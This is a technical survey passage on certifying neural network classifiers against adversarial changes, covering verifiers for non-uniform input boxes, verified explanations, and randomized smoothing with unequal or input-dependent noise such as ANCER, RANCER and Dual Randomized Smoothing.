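Most current verifiers try to prove that a given box is safe. They can handle unequal half-widths without an extension, because VNN-LIB, the standard format for such problems, lets the user set a lower and an upper limit for each input separately. A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample by giving the input limits and then a condition such as "the score of class 0 is no higher than the score of class 1". If the verifier proves that no input satisfies both the limits and the condition, the box is safe.

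The first version of VNN-LIB had no formal syntax, so verifiers adopted incompatible variants, and it did not specify whether a network's arithmetic was exact or rounded. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds a precise grammar, number types and support for several networks in one problem. The grammar also permits sums and products of input variables, so a user could in principle describe a tilted box.

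Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that every benchmark in the main track came with a VNN-LIB 2.0 version. Several benchmarks use boxes that are not uniform:

| Benchmark | What the box contains | Inputs | Network parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | a range for each state variable of a control system | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 |
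| safeNLP | the numerical representations of reworded versions of a sentence | 30 | 4,000 |
| MetaRoom | the range of each pixel as a camera moves slightly | 5,376 | 466,000–7.4 million |
| VGGNet16 | changes to between one pixel value and all of them | 150,528 | 138 million |

Such a box can contain far more than the changes that motivated it. In MetaRoom the camera moves along a single line or turns about a single axis, so the real images form a curve. The box contains that curve and every other combination of pixel values within the ranges. A proof for the box therefore covers the camera's movement, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position could produce.

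The verifier α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP in 2026, ahead of Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. α,β-CROWN had also won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). It starts from linear bounds like those above but optimizes their slopes. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases (branch and bound), for example one where a hidden sum is positive and one where it is negative. In the small network, splitting on z₂ removes the approximation. The score is 2 + 4δ₁ in one case and 2 + 2δ₁ + δ₂ in the other, so its minimum over the box with half-widths 0.2 and 0.8 is exactly 0.8. However, n undecided ReLUs can lead to 2ⁿ cases.

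A verifier can run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to certify. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of α,β-CROWN on six such image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 5% of the 60,000 problems overall, and on 14% of those for a wide seven-layer CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 2/255.

Rounding errors matter most for boxes that extend as far as a proof allows. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the stated box, so one verifier could prove a box safe while another received credit for a counterexample to that claim. Since 2026, counterexamples must lie exactly inside the box. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses errors in the proofs by checking the bounds over a box in the proof language Lean before it accepts a certificate.

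### Searching for the box with a verifier

*LEVIS* (2024), like Liu, looks for the largest region that can be verified instead of checking one that the user supplies. Researchers working on verified explanations look for a different kind of box. A verified explanation is a set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the label while all the others vary by up to ε. The corresponding box has a half-width of zero for each fixed feature and ε for each of the others. Its volume is therefore zero, so researchers try to maximize the number of features that can vary instead.

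The usual algorithm goes through the features one at a time. It adds the next feature to the free ones and uses a verifier to check whether the box is still safe. If it is, the feature stays free. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the feature stays fixed. With ε = 0.6 in the small network, changing feature 1 alone can flip the label but changing feature 2 alone cannot, so the explanation consists of feature 1. With many features, the result can depend on the order in which the algorithm tries them.

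Better search strategies have made this much faster. On one MNIST digit, the method in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) cut the number of fixed pixels from 187 to 137 and the running time by a factor of 12. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reuses the case splits and near-counterexamples from one query in the next, which made the search up to 16 times as fast on small networks.

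They also handle queries that time out differently. The standard method fixes the feature being tested, even though changing it might be harmless. Their version marks it as unknown and lets it vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. On a seven-layer convolutional network with about 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters, the average MNIST explanation left 327 of the 784 pixels free to change by 0.25. The verifier found counterexamples for 207 of the others and could not settle 249. This took about 1.2 hours per image, compared with 4 hours for the standard method, which found no counterexamples. On CIFAR-10 the times were 1.8 and 7.1 hours. These averages cover only three images per dataset, but the network is far larger than Liu's, which had at most 3,072 hidden units. However, the search decides only whether a pixel may vary, while Liu's method also finds how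 far.

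## Certifying an ellipsoid by smoothing with unequal noise

Certifying a box means following bounds through every layer of the network, and in large networks these bounds become too loose to be useful. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It certifies the result of a vote among the predictions for many noisy copies of the input, and the shape of the certified region depends on the shape of the noise.

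### Equal noise gives a ball

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ to every feature. Let p_A be the probability that the network returns the winning class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. They prove that the vote cannot change within an ℓ₂ distance of

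R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With two classes this simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). A class that wins 90% of the votes gets a radius of 1.28σ, and one that wins 99% gets 2.33σ.

The proof works by finding the worst possible network. Moving the input by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all networks that give the winning class a share p_A of the votes before the move, the one that loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its winning class keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. This share is above one half when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and the winning class of every other network keeps at least as large a share.

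The vote shares alone cannot certify any change longer than R, because for each such change some network has the same shares at the original input and a different winner at the changed one. The region they can certify is therefore exactly a ball of radius R. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses the same bound and describes isotropic Gaussian noise as a well-known scheme for images.

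In the linear example, with weights 4 and 1 and a score of 2, noise with σ = 0.5 gives the score a standard deviation of 0.5√17 = 2.06. The winning share is Φ(2/2.06) = Φ(0.970), or 83%. The certified radius is 0.5 × 0.970 = 0.485, which is the exact distance to the boundary and would be the same for any other σ.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They first classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class. They then classify 100,000 new copies and use the number of votes for that class to compute a lower bound on p_A, which has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. They use 1 minus this bound as an upper bound on p_B. If the bound on p_A is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it returns the class and a radius within which the prediction should not change. The chance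 that it returns a wrong result is also at most 0.1%.

For example, if 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ. Even if every copy agrees, the bound is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. Certifying a larger radius requires stronger noise or many more samples.

Stronger noise makes images harder to recognize. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the voting classifier is right on 67% of clean images, and its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 is 49%. With σ = 1, its certified accuracy at a radius of 3 is 12%, but it is right on only 44% of clean images. (A radius of 1 allows a change of about 25 steps, on the 0–255 scale, in each of 100 pixel values.) With σ = 0.25 and 150,528 features, the noise has a typical length of 97, far larger than the changes it protects against, so Cohen and colleagues train the network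 on noisy images.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate requires far fewer noisy copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can exploit this with a change just inside the certified radius, which may bring the vote close enough to a tie that a classifier using few copies abstains, even though the certificate is correct.

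### Unequal noise gives an ellipsoid

Now let feature i receive noise with its own standard deviation σᵢ, and measure each feature in units of its noise, so that a change δᵢ becomes δᵢ/σᵢ. In these units the noise is isotropic with standard deviation 1. The theorem makes no assumptions about the network, so it still applies, and the vote is safe as long as

(δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δ_d/σ_d)² ≤ r², with r = ½ · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

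In the original units, this region is an ellipsoid with half-widths σᵢr. The vote shares now come from the unequal noise. Because the rescaling is reversible, the earlier limit still applies, so the vote shares alone cannot certify anything outside this ellipsoid. Hong and colleagues apply the same argument to rotated noise and to any noise distribution with a known isotropic guarantee.

With noise levels of 0.25 and 1 in the linear example, the two features contribute equally to the noise in the score, whose standard deviation is √(1² + 1²) = 1.414. The winning share is Φ(2/1.414) = Φ(1.414), or 92%, and r is 1.414. The half-widths are 0.25 × 1.414 = 0.354 and 1 × 1.414 = 1.414, which give the largest safe axis-aligned ellipsoid. Doubling both noise levels halves r and leaves the ellipsoid unchanged, so only their ratio matters. With 100,000 samples, the confidence bound shrinks the half-widths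 by about 1%.

Eiras and colleagues had derived the ellipsoid in 2021 by a different route, from a bound on how fast the vote can change. Let g(x) be the probability of one class under the noise. Φ⁻¹(g(x)) changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, with distance measured in units of the noise. This is because, for a given value g(x) = p, g changes fastest in a given direction when the network again has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction. The rate of change is then the height of the normal curve at Φ⁻¹(p), and converting g to Φ⁻¹(g) divides the rate by exactly this height. As the input moves, Φ⁻¹(g) falls by at most 1 per unit for the winning class and rises by at most 1 for the runner-up, so the winner cannot change until the input has moved at least half the initial gap between the two values.

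Hong and colleagues argue that such bounds on the rate of change are typically looser than their rescaling argument. For Gaussian noise, however, both arguments give the same formula, so a difference in tightness cannot explain any advantage here.

### Uniform noise and the stretched diamond

The second route also works for ℓ₁. Eiras and colleagues spread the noise on feature i evenly between −λᵢ and λᵢ. Moving the feature by δᵢ slides this interval along. The old and new intervals differ only by a piece of length |δᵢ| at each end, so the probability of a class can change by at most |δᵢ|/(2λᵢ). Adding up these changes over all features, and allowing the winner to fall while the runner-up rises, gives the certificate

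|δ₁|/λ₁ + … + |δ_d|/λ_d ≤ p_A − p_B.

The certified region is a generalized cross-polytope (a stretched diamond) with half-widths λᵢ(p_A − p_B). Since p_A − p_B is at most 1, no half-width can exceed the range of the noise on its feature.

Unlike the Gaussian certificate, this one is not exact on the linear example. With noise ranges of 0.5 and 2, the winning class gets 7/8 of the votes, and the certified diamond has half-widths of 0.375 and 1.5, compared with 0.5 and 2 for the largest safe diamond. Ranges ten times as wide raise the certified half-widths to 0.49 and 1.95. But the vote is then close, 55% to 45%, so the confidence bound from 100,000 samples reduces both half-widths by about a tenth, to 0.44 and 1.75.

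### Choosing the noise for each image

A badly chosen shape is worse than a ball. If the noise levels in the linear example are swapped, to 1 and 0.25, the half-widths become 0.5 and 0.125. That ellipsoid has about a quarter of the disc's area. Eiras and colleagues expected different images to need different shapes, so their method, ANCER, searches for a separate set of noise levels θ₁ to θ_d for every test image. It aims to solve

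maximize r · (θ₁θ₂…θ_d)^(1/d), subject to r · minᵢ θᵢ ≥ r_iso.

The objective is the proxy radius. The constraint requires the ellipsoid to contain the best ball from isotropic noise, whose radius is r_iso. Here r depends on all the noise levels, since they affect the vote, and this makes the problem hard to solve directly. ANCER instead works on a relaxed version,

maximize r · (θ₁θ₂…θ_d)^(1/d) + κ · r · minᵢ θᵢ, subject to θᵢ ≥ θ_iso for every i,

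where κ is a positive constant and θ_iso is the best isotropic noise level for the image. The second term rewards a large inner ball but no longer guarantees one.

The search starts with every noise level at θ_iso and takes 100 gradient steps. At each step it does the following:

1. It draws 100 samples of standard noise and multiplies them by the current noise levels, which lets the gradient pass through to those levels.
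2. It averages the network's confidence in each class over the 100 noisy copies and estimates r from the two highest averages. Confidences change smoothly with the noise, whereas votes jump.
3. It adjusts the noise levels to increase the objective, and raises any that have fallen below θ_iso back to it.

The usual procedure, with 100 and then 100,000 new samples, then certifies the image under the chosen noise.

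In the linear example with κ = 1, the relaxed objective is largest for an ellipsoid with half-widths of about 0.41 and 1.12. Its area is much larger than that of the disc of radius 0.485, but because of the relaxation, the ellipsoid no longer contains the disc.

If a method chooses noise separately for each input, the noise must also stay the same throughout the certified region. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves this for noise that is equal in all directions, and the next section explains the condition.

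### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Eiras and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks on the full CIFAR-10 test set and ResNet-50 networks on 500 ImageNet images. They compared ANCER with a fixed noise level and with an isotropic level optimized for each image, which Alfarra and colleagues proposed in 2020. The table covers networks trained on noisy images, as Cohen and colleagues recommend. Accuracies are in percent and combine results from networks trained at several noise levels. The averages count a misclassified image as zero.

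| Dataset and noise | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 | Average certified radius | Average proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fixed | 86 | 51 | 27 | 6 | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| CIFAR-10, isotropic, per image | 82 | 62 | 39 | 14 | 1.117 | 1.117 |
| CIFAR-10, ANCER | 86 | 77 | 53 | 17 | 1.449 | 1.772 |
| ImageNet, fixed | 70 | 56 | 41 | 19 | 1.098 | 1.098 |
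| ImageNet, isotropic, per image | 71 | 59 | 46 | 24 | 1.234 | 1.234 |
| ImageNet, ANCER | 70 | 70 | 62 | 42 | 1.810 | 1.981 |

Most of ANCER's improvement over isotropic noise comes from certifying a larger ball, not from stretching the region. On ImageNet, the largest ball inside ANCER's ellipsoid has an average radius 47% above that of the isotropic method, and the average proxy radius is only another 9% higher. On CIFAR-10 the figures are 30% and 22%. By comparison, the best ellipsoid for a linear classifier with random weights has a proxy radius 89% above the isotropic ball's, but the largest ball inside it is much smaller.

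The gains were smaller with two other training methods. With SmoothAdv, which combines smoothing with adversarial training, the average certified radius on CIFAR-10 rose from 1.011 with per-image isotropic noise to 1.224 with ANCER. With MACER, which includes the certified radius in the training objective, it rose from 1.007 to 1.136. But for MACER, certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was lower with ANCER (34%) than with per-image isotropic noise (40%) or fixed noise (37%).

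An average can rise while some images lose protection, so Eiras and colleagues also counted the images on which ANCER did at least as well as both alternatives:

| Dataset and training | Certified radius at least as large (%) | Proxy radius at least as large (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noisy images | 83 | 93 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 73 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | 50 | 69 |
| ImageNet, noisy images | 94 | 96 |
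| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | 90 | 93 |

The ANCER paper cites the proxy-radius figures as evidence that its certificate is superior for over 90% of images in every case but MACER. But only the certified radius shows whether the ellipsoid contains the competing balls, and by that measure the rate on CIFAR-10 is between 50% and 83%.

For ℓ₁ on CIFAR-10, the average certified radius was 0.775 with fixed noise, 0.946 with per-image isotropic noise and 0.980 with ANCER. ANCER's average proxy radius was 1.104. Its certified radius was at least as large as the others on nearly every CIFAR-10 image and on 97% of ImageNet images. This is consistent with the geometry, since a diamond that touches the boundary at one corner can still grow along its other axes.

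The search adds little to the running time because certification already needs 100,000 noisy copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, ANCER took 2.7 seconds per image, compared with 1.6 for fixed noise. On ImageNet, it took 147 seconds, compared with 109.5.

### Why the inner ball grew

The inner ball grew because the vote became more decisive, while the smallest noise level stayed about the same. Eiras and colleagues found this with SmoothAdv networks on CIFAR-10, even after giving the isotropic method 100 extra steps in case it had stopped too early. They attribute it to noise that fits the decision boundary better.

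ANCER never lets a noise level fall below its isotropic starting point, so it can only add noise. For a linear classifier, extra noise always makes the vote closer. But a neural network's boundary can bend so that extra noise in some features moves more of the noisy copies into the winning class, and ANCER searches for such features. Better alignment is a plausible description of the result, but the experiment does not identify which property of the boundary makes it possible.

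The chosen noise tends to be stronger on background pixels than on the object. For SmoothAdv networks trained with σ = 1, the largest noise level in an image reached five times the smallest for some images. Eiras and colleagues infer that the decision boundary can be five times as far away in some directions as in others. The true differences are much larger, because in CIFAR-10 the distance to a flat boundary along a random direction is typically about 80 times the shortest distance. An ellipsoid whose axes align with single pixels cannot capture most of these differences, and 100 optimization steps from equal noise levels may not find all the ones it could capture.

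### One noise shape for all images

If all images had the same weak pixels, a single noise shape would do, and there would be no need to search for a new one each time. Eiras and colleagues tested this by averaging ANCER's noise levels over the CIFAR-10 images and certifying every image with the average. The results are for a SmoothAdv network trained with σ = 1:

| Noise | Certified accuracy at radius 0 (%) | At 0.5 (%) | Average certified radius | Average proxy radius |
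|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, isotropic | 45 | 35 | 0.565 | 0.565 |
| Per image, isotropic | 41 | 36 | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| ANCER | 44 | 41 | 0.871 | 0.992 |
| ANCER's average | 29 | 21 | 0.329 | 0.379 |

The averaged shape did far worse than isotropic noise, and Eiras and colleagues conclude that unequal noise has to suit each image. This seems to contradict *On Certifying Non-uniform Bound against Adversarial Attacks*, where Liu and colleagues found that each pixel's limit looks similar across MNIST images.

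An obvious reason is that MNIST digits are centred on an empty background, so the same pixels matter in most images, whereas the object in a CIFAR-10 photograph can be almost anywhere.

But the averaging test changes both the strength and the shape of the noise, which weakens it as evidence. Accuracy at radius 0 fell from 44% to 29%, which suggests that the averaged noise was too strong for many images. Rescaling the average to the strength used in training would have separated the two effects. The table also suggests that the noise shapes share a pattern across images. When all images use one noise shape, the proxy radius divided by the certified radius equals the geometric mean of the noise levels divided by the smallest level, which is 1.15 here. If the shapes for different images were unrelated, averaging thousands of them would have evened out the noise levels and brought this ratio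 close to 1.

Hong and colleagues (2025) obtained better results with a shared shape by training the network and the noise together. A small added network produces one noise level for each pixel, the same for every image, and the training loss rewards both strong noise and correct answers under that noise. Compared with isotropic noise, this increased certified accuracy modestly when measured by certified radius and much more when measured by proxy radius. They attribute the difference to the network's ability to keep noise low on the important pixels and raise it elsewhere, which increases the geometric mean of the noise levels but not the minimum.

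On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the learned noise was weaker in the key area of the image. On ImageNet no such area emerged, probably because the photographs are too varied. A simple preset pattern with more noise towards the edges did slightly better than isotropic noise by certified radius on MNIST, but worse on CIFAR-10. A noise pattern shared by all images can therefore help if the network learns to handle it, but mostly by increasing the volume of the certified region.

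### Rotated ellipsoids

Each axis of an ANCER ellipsoid corresponds to a single pixel. RANCER, by Rumezhak and colleagues, allows rotated ellipsoids. It takes the axes from the second derivatives of the loss, then chooses the noise level along each axis much as ANCER does. The certificate needs no new proof because rotating the noise is the same as rotating the input.

They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with these results:

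| Noise | Certified accuracy at 0.25 (%) | At 0.5 (%) | At 1.0 (%) | Average certified radius | Average proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 56 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Isotropic, per image | 38 | 15 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ANCER | 75 | 43 | 7 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| RANCER | 81 | 48 | 11 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

All these radii are much smaller than those in Eiras and colleagues' main results. The drop from 56% to 1% with fixed noise is typical of a low noise level, where the limit of about 3.8σ is reached at a small radius. The useful comparison is between the last two rows, where rotation adds 0.07 to the average certified radius.

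That is a small gain given what rotation makes possible. In the linear example, an ellipsoid with one axis parallel to the boundary can be any length along that axis. But RANCER's ellipsoids are no more elongated than ANCER's. Their average proxy radius is 1.5 times their average certified radius, compared with 1.6 times for ANCER. One likely reason is that the algorithm keeps every noise level within a set range around its starting value, which limits the length of each axis.

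Rumezhak and colleagues also argue for putting more noise in the directions where the loss curves most, because the network is least robust there. The linear example, where the loss curves only along the shortest route to the boundary, suggests the opposite. Noise of 1 in that direction and 0.25 parallel to the boundary gives half-widths of 0.485 and 0.12, respectively. Swapping the noise levels leaves the first half-width at 0.485 but increases the second to 1.94. When they set the noise levels directly from the curvature, the noise became too strong and the results got worse. The final method avoids this by starting from equal noise and adjusting it through a search.

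The rotation takes more time and memory. RANCER took 19.1 seconds per image, compared with 7.65 for ANCER on the same hardware, and could process only 4 images at a time instead of 128. At four bytes per number, the rotation matrices take up 38 megabytes per CIFAR-10 image and 377 gigabytes for the full test set.

### Smoothing in a subspace of the data

A designer can also remove some directions from the input altogether, rather than search for directions in which the network happens to be safe. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the training images vary most. For CIFAR-10 they keep 450 of the 3,072 directions. Their classifier reduces an image to its 450 coordinates, adds isotropic noise to these, turns each noisy version back into an image, and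 returns the class the network predicts most often. An earlier paper, *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020), also proposed adding noise only within such a subspace, and showed that 200 directions are enough to reconstruct CIFAR images with little error.

Smoothing certifies a ball of radius R in the 450 coordinates. A change to the image affects the classifier only through these coordinates, so the label is guaranteed not to change as long as the part of the change within the kept directions has length at most R, however large the rest is. The certified region is a cylinder, the limit of an ellipsoid as 2,622 of its half-widths grow to infinity. The directions and the noise are the same for every image, so the guarantee does not need ANCER's further condition.

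The cylinder has infinite volume, so Pfrommer and colleagues count only the part inside the cube of possible images, with pixel values in a range of length 1. Its exact volume is hard to compute. With d features and p kept directions, they prove that it is at least

(volume of a p-dimensional ball of radius R) × (1 − 2R − 2t)^(d−p).

Here t is the smallest distance from uniform grey that the image can reach by changing only along the discarded directions. The bound relies on the theorem that every slice through the centre of a unit cube has volume at least 1.

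On the two datasets they tested, the results were:

| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy (%) | Median certified volume, as a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, isotropic smoothing | 87.8 | −4377 |
| CIFAR-10, ANCER | 87.4 | −3881 |
| CIFAR-10, projected smoothing | 85.8 | −3175 |
| SVHN, isotropic smoothing | 92.6 | −4280 |
| SVHN, ANCER | 91.2 | −4031 |
| SVHN, projected smoothing | 91.4 | −1578 |

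On CIFAR-10, projected smoothing certifies a region whose volume is 706 orders of magnitude larger than ANCER's, even though Pfrommer and colleagues used an optimistic version of ANCER. That is a factor of 1.7 for each of the 3,072 dimensions. On SVHN, where 150 directions are enough, the factor per dimension is 6.3.

These volumes measure very little of the protection within the kept directions. As R grows, the ball in the formula gets larger but the other factor shrinks, and the product peaks at R = p(1 − 2t)/(2d), which for CIFAR-10 is at most 0.073. An image with a certified radius of 1 therefore counts for no more than one with a radius of 0.073. The radii in the kept directions are similar to those of ordinary smoothing, so the entire advantage comes from the directions that the classifier discards.

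That advantage matters only if an attacker could have used those directions against an ordinary network. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked one using only directions in which the data vary little, which together account for 1% of the variance on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded about as often as standard PGD but needed an ℓ∞ bound roughly four times as large, and random noise of the same size did much less damage. Projection therefore removes a real weakness, but an attacker can still use the directions it keeps, which include more effective ones.

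Checking whether the certificate covers a particular change takes almost no computation, because it only requires projecting the change and measuring its length. The volume bound takes more, because finding t requires solving a linear program for every image. This took about 16 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 19 on SVHN, and for ImageNet the program did not fit in the machine's memory.

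## When noise chosen separately for each input breaks the guarantee

The smoothing certificate assumes that the noise distribution stays the same when an attacker changes the input. ANCER and RANCER choose a distribution separately for each image, so a small change to the image may also change the distribution.

### The certified classifier and the deployed one

Let g(z; u) be the class that wins the vote at input z under the noise chosen for input u. A certificate computed at x proves that

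g(x + δ; x) = g(x; x)

for every change δ in the certified region. The deployed system has only the input it receives. If that input is x + δ, the system chooses noise for x + δ and returns g(x + δ; x + δ), which the certificate does not cover. The certificate is sound for the deployed system only if this answer also equals g(x; x) throughout the region.

A one-dimensional example shows how badly the guarantee can fail. Suppose that the network is f(z) = sign(z) and that the noise added to an input x has a standard deviation of 3 and a mean of 10 · sign(x). A non-zero mean is allowed because shifting all the noisy copies by a fixed amount does not affect the proof. At the input 0.1, the noisy copies centre on 10.1 and all but 0.04% of them are positive, so the certified radius is 10.1. This radius is correct if the noise mean stays at 10, because the decision boundary is then at −10. But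 if the deployed system receives −0.1, the noise mean becomes −10, so a change of only 0.2 in the input flips the label from positive to negative.

The system also certifies the negative label at −0.1, again with a radius of 10.1. Each certificate covers the other input, and the two give opposite labels. With fixed noise, such a contradiction can arise only from rare sampling errors.

The deployed system in this example gives the same answers as the unsmoothed network, and its true margin at 0.1 is 0.1. Replacing the 10 with 1,000 would raise the certified radius to 1,000.1 without changing any answers.

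ANCER's noise always has a mean of zero, but varying only the noise level can cause the same failure. Suppose a network returns class A between −1 and 1 and class B everywhere else. At the input 0, with a noise level of 0.5, A gets 95% of the votes and a certified radius of about 0.85. If the noise level is 3 at the input 0.1, which is within that radius, most noisy copies fall outside the interval and B wins with 74% of the votes.

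### Storing earlier answers

One repair is to store earlier answers and check each new one against them. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, keep a list of all earlier inputs with their labels and certified regions. For a new input, the system chooses the noise, takes the vote and computes a region as usual. It then compares the result with every stored region that has a different label:

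- If the new input lies inside a stored region, it takes the stored label, and its own region shrinks to fit inside the stored one.
- If the new input lies outside but the two regions overlap, it keeps its label, and its region shrinks until they no longer overlap.

Eiras and colleagues use the same procedure for ANCER, except that the system abstains when a new input falls inside a stored region with another label. Finding the largest ellipsoid that fits inside another ellipsoid is too hard. Even testing whether two ellipsoids overlap takes some computation, so ANCER first checks whether the balls that enclose them overlap, and runs the exact test only if they do.

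In the one-dimensional example, the answers now depend on which input arrives first. If 0.1 arrives first, the system stores a positive label for everything within 10.1, so −0.1 later gets a positive label. If −0.1 arrives first, 0.1 gets a negative label. ANCER's version would abstain on the second input in either case.

An attacker can exploit this by submitting an altered image x + δ before anyone has submitted the original, x. The list contains nothing about x, so the system returns the label that wins the vote at x + δ and stores that label with a region around x + δ. If the label is wrong and x later falls inside the region, x gets the wrong label under Alfarra's rule and no label under ANCER's.

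The stored regions guarantee only that later answers agree with earlier ones. With fixed noise, if the certified radius at x is larger than the size of δ, x + δ gets the same label as x even if nobody ever submits x. This difference matters for most attacks, because a camera pointed at an altered road sign has usually not photographed the same scene without the alteration.

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that results can depend on the order of the inputs, but in their experiments no two images with different labels had overlapping regions. They think this is mainly because images lie very far apart compared with certified radii, which are at most about four times the noise level. Eiras and colleagues found few overlaps and counted every one as an abstention. These test sets contain only unaltered images, whereas an attacker creates an input close to an existing one, so the tests are weak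 evidence that overlaps would be rare under attack.

The list would make certificates valid even without smoothing. Alfarra and colleagues point out that a system could assign any radius and enforce it by repeating stored labels. They argue that large radii would make such a system inaccurate, because later inputs would fall inside the regions of earlier ones. But if test images are as far apart as the paper reports, the radii could grow considerably before accuracy on unaltered images fell. Comparing the certified accuracy of a system that stores regions with that of a fixed-noise classifier is therefore misleading.

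The measured gains are moderate. For networks trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 40% with fixed noise to 48% with a noise level chosen for each image, and to 50% when the noise level was also chosen for each image during training. On ImageNet, the figures were 49%, 54% and 58%.

The list also grows with every input, and the system must compare each new input with all the stored ones. For ImageNet, an ANCER entry needs 150,528 pixel values and as many half-widths, or 1.2 megabytes at four bytes per number. A million inputs would take 1.2 terabytes. Even a simple prediction requires the full certification procedure, whereas a fixed-noise classifier can often answer after 100 noisy copies. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, storing regions also prevents the system from processing inputs in parallel.

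Eiras and colleagues suggest speeding up the comparisons with k-d trees, a data structure for finding nearby points, although these lose most of their advantage in thousands of dimensions. They also suggest clearing the list whenever the model changes, which would end every guarantee the system had already given. They consider ANCER suitable for offline uses where prediction time is not critical.

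### Limiting how fast the noise can change

The noise can also vary slowly enough for the certificate to account for the change. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann took this approach in *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021). In high dimensions, however, even a tiny change in the noise level can reverse a vote.

Gaussian noise with level σ on d features has a typical length of σ√d, with a standard deviation of only about σ/√2. Nearly all noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image therefore lie in a thin shell about 55.4σ from the image. Suppose a network returns class A within about 57.1σ of the image, a sphere that contains 99% of the noisy copies, and class B outside it. If the noise level rises by 3% while the image stays the same, the typical length of the noise reaches the sphere's radius, half of the copies fall outside, and the vote is tied.

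In general, raising the noise level by a fraction Φ⁻¹(p_A)/√(2d) is enough to tie the vote for this network, where p_A is the winning class's share. With a 99% share, that is 5.9% for MNIST, 3.0% for CIFAR-10 and 0.4% for ImageNet. A certificate based only on vote shares cannot rule out such a network, so it cannot allow the noise level to vary by more than this within the certified region. Any smaller variation also reduces the certified radius.

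*Dual Randomized Smoothing* says that this severely limits how much the noise can adapt. The CIFAR-10 results that Hong and colleagues list for the method are consistent with that. Its certified accuracy is 43% at a radius of 0.5, the same as with Cohen's fixed noise, and 18% at a radius of 1, compared with 22% for fixed noise.

### Choosing the noise from a noisy copy

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024), by Lyu and colleagues, gives a guarantee that covers the adaptive choice. The system splits a fixed noise budget between two steps. It first uses a noisy version of the input to decide how to process the input, then adds fresh noise and classifies the result. Because the decision uses only the noisy version, a small change to the input can change the probability of each decision only slightly.

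For Gaussian noise, the accounting is simple. Two independent noisy versions with levels σ₁ and σ₂ reveal as much about a shift of the input as a single version with level σ, where

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂².

The usual certificate then applies to the whole two-step procedure, with this combined σ.

Suppose the system in the one-dimensional example uses the sign of a noisy version of the input to choose between the means 10 and −10, and both steps have a noise level of 1. At the input 0.1, the noisy version is positive 54% of the time. The second step almost always follows that choice, so the final vote is also 54% to 46%. The combined noise level is 0.71, and the certified radius is 0.71 × Φ⁻¹(0.54), or about 0.07. The certificate is valid because the majority label doesn't change until a distance of 0.1.

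Each step has to work with more noise than a one-step method with the same guarantee. With an equal split, both noise levels are √2 times the combined level. The first step therefore has to improve the second enough to make up for the extra noise. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, the method is designed for ℓ∞ attacks, does not extend to ℓ₂, and adapts less flexibly to individual inputs.

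### Proving that the choice of noise stays the same

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* allows the noise level to differ between inputs as long as it is constant around each certified input. If the system uses the same noise level everywhere within a distance R_σ of an input x, it is identical within that ball to a classifier with fixed noise, so the ordinary certificate applies. If that certificate has radius R_c, the system's label is certified not to change within the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

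The second part is to prove that the chosen noise level is constant near the image. A separate classifier predicts which of the available levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, is best for the image. Smoothing this classifier with fixed noise certifies that its prediction, and therefore the noise level, does not change within a distance R_σ of the image.

Because both certificates rely on sampling, each can fail with a small probability. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of the two probabilities, even if the failures are related. Splitting the usual 0.1% error allowance between the two certificates barely reduces the certified radius. With 100,000 noisy copies, a noise level of 1 and an estimated vote share of 99%, the radius falls from 2.2900 to 2.2877.

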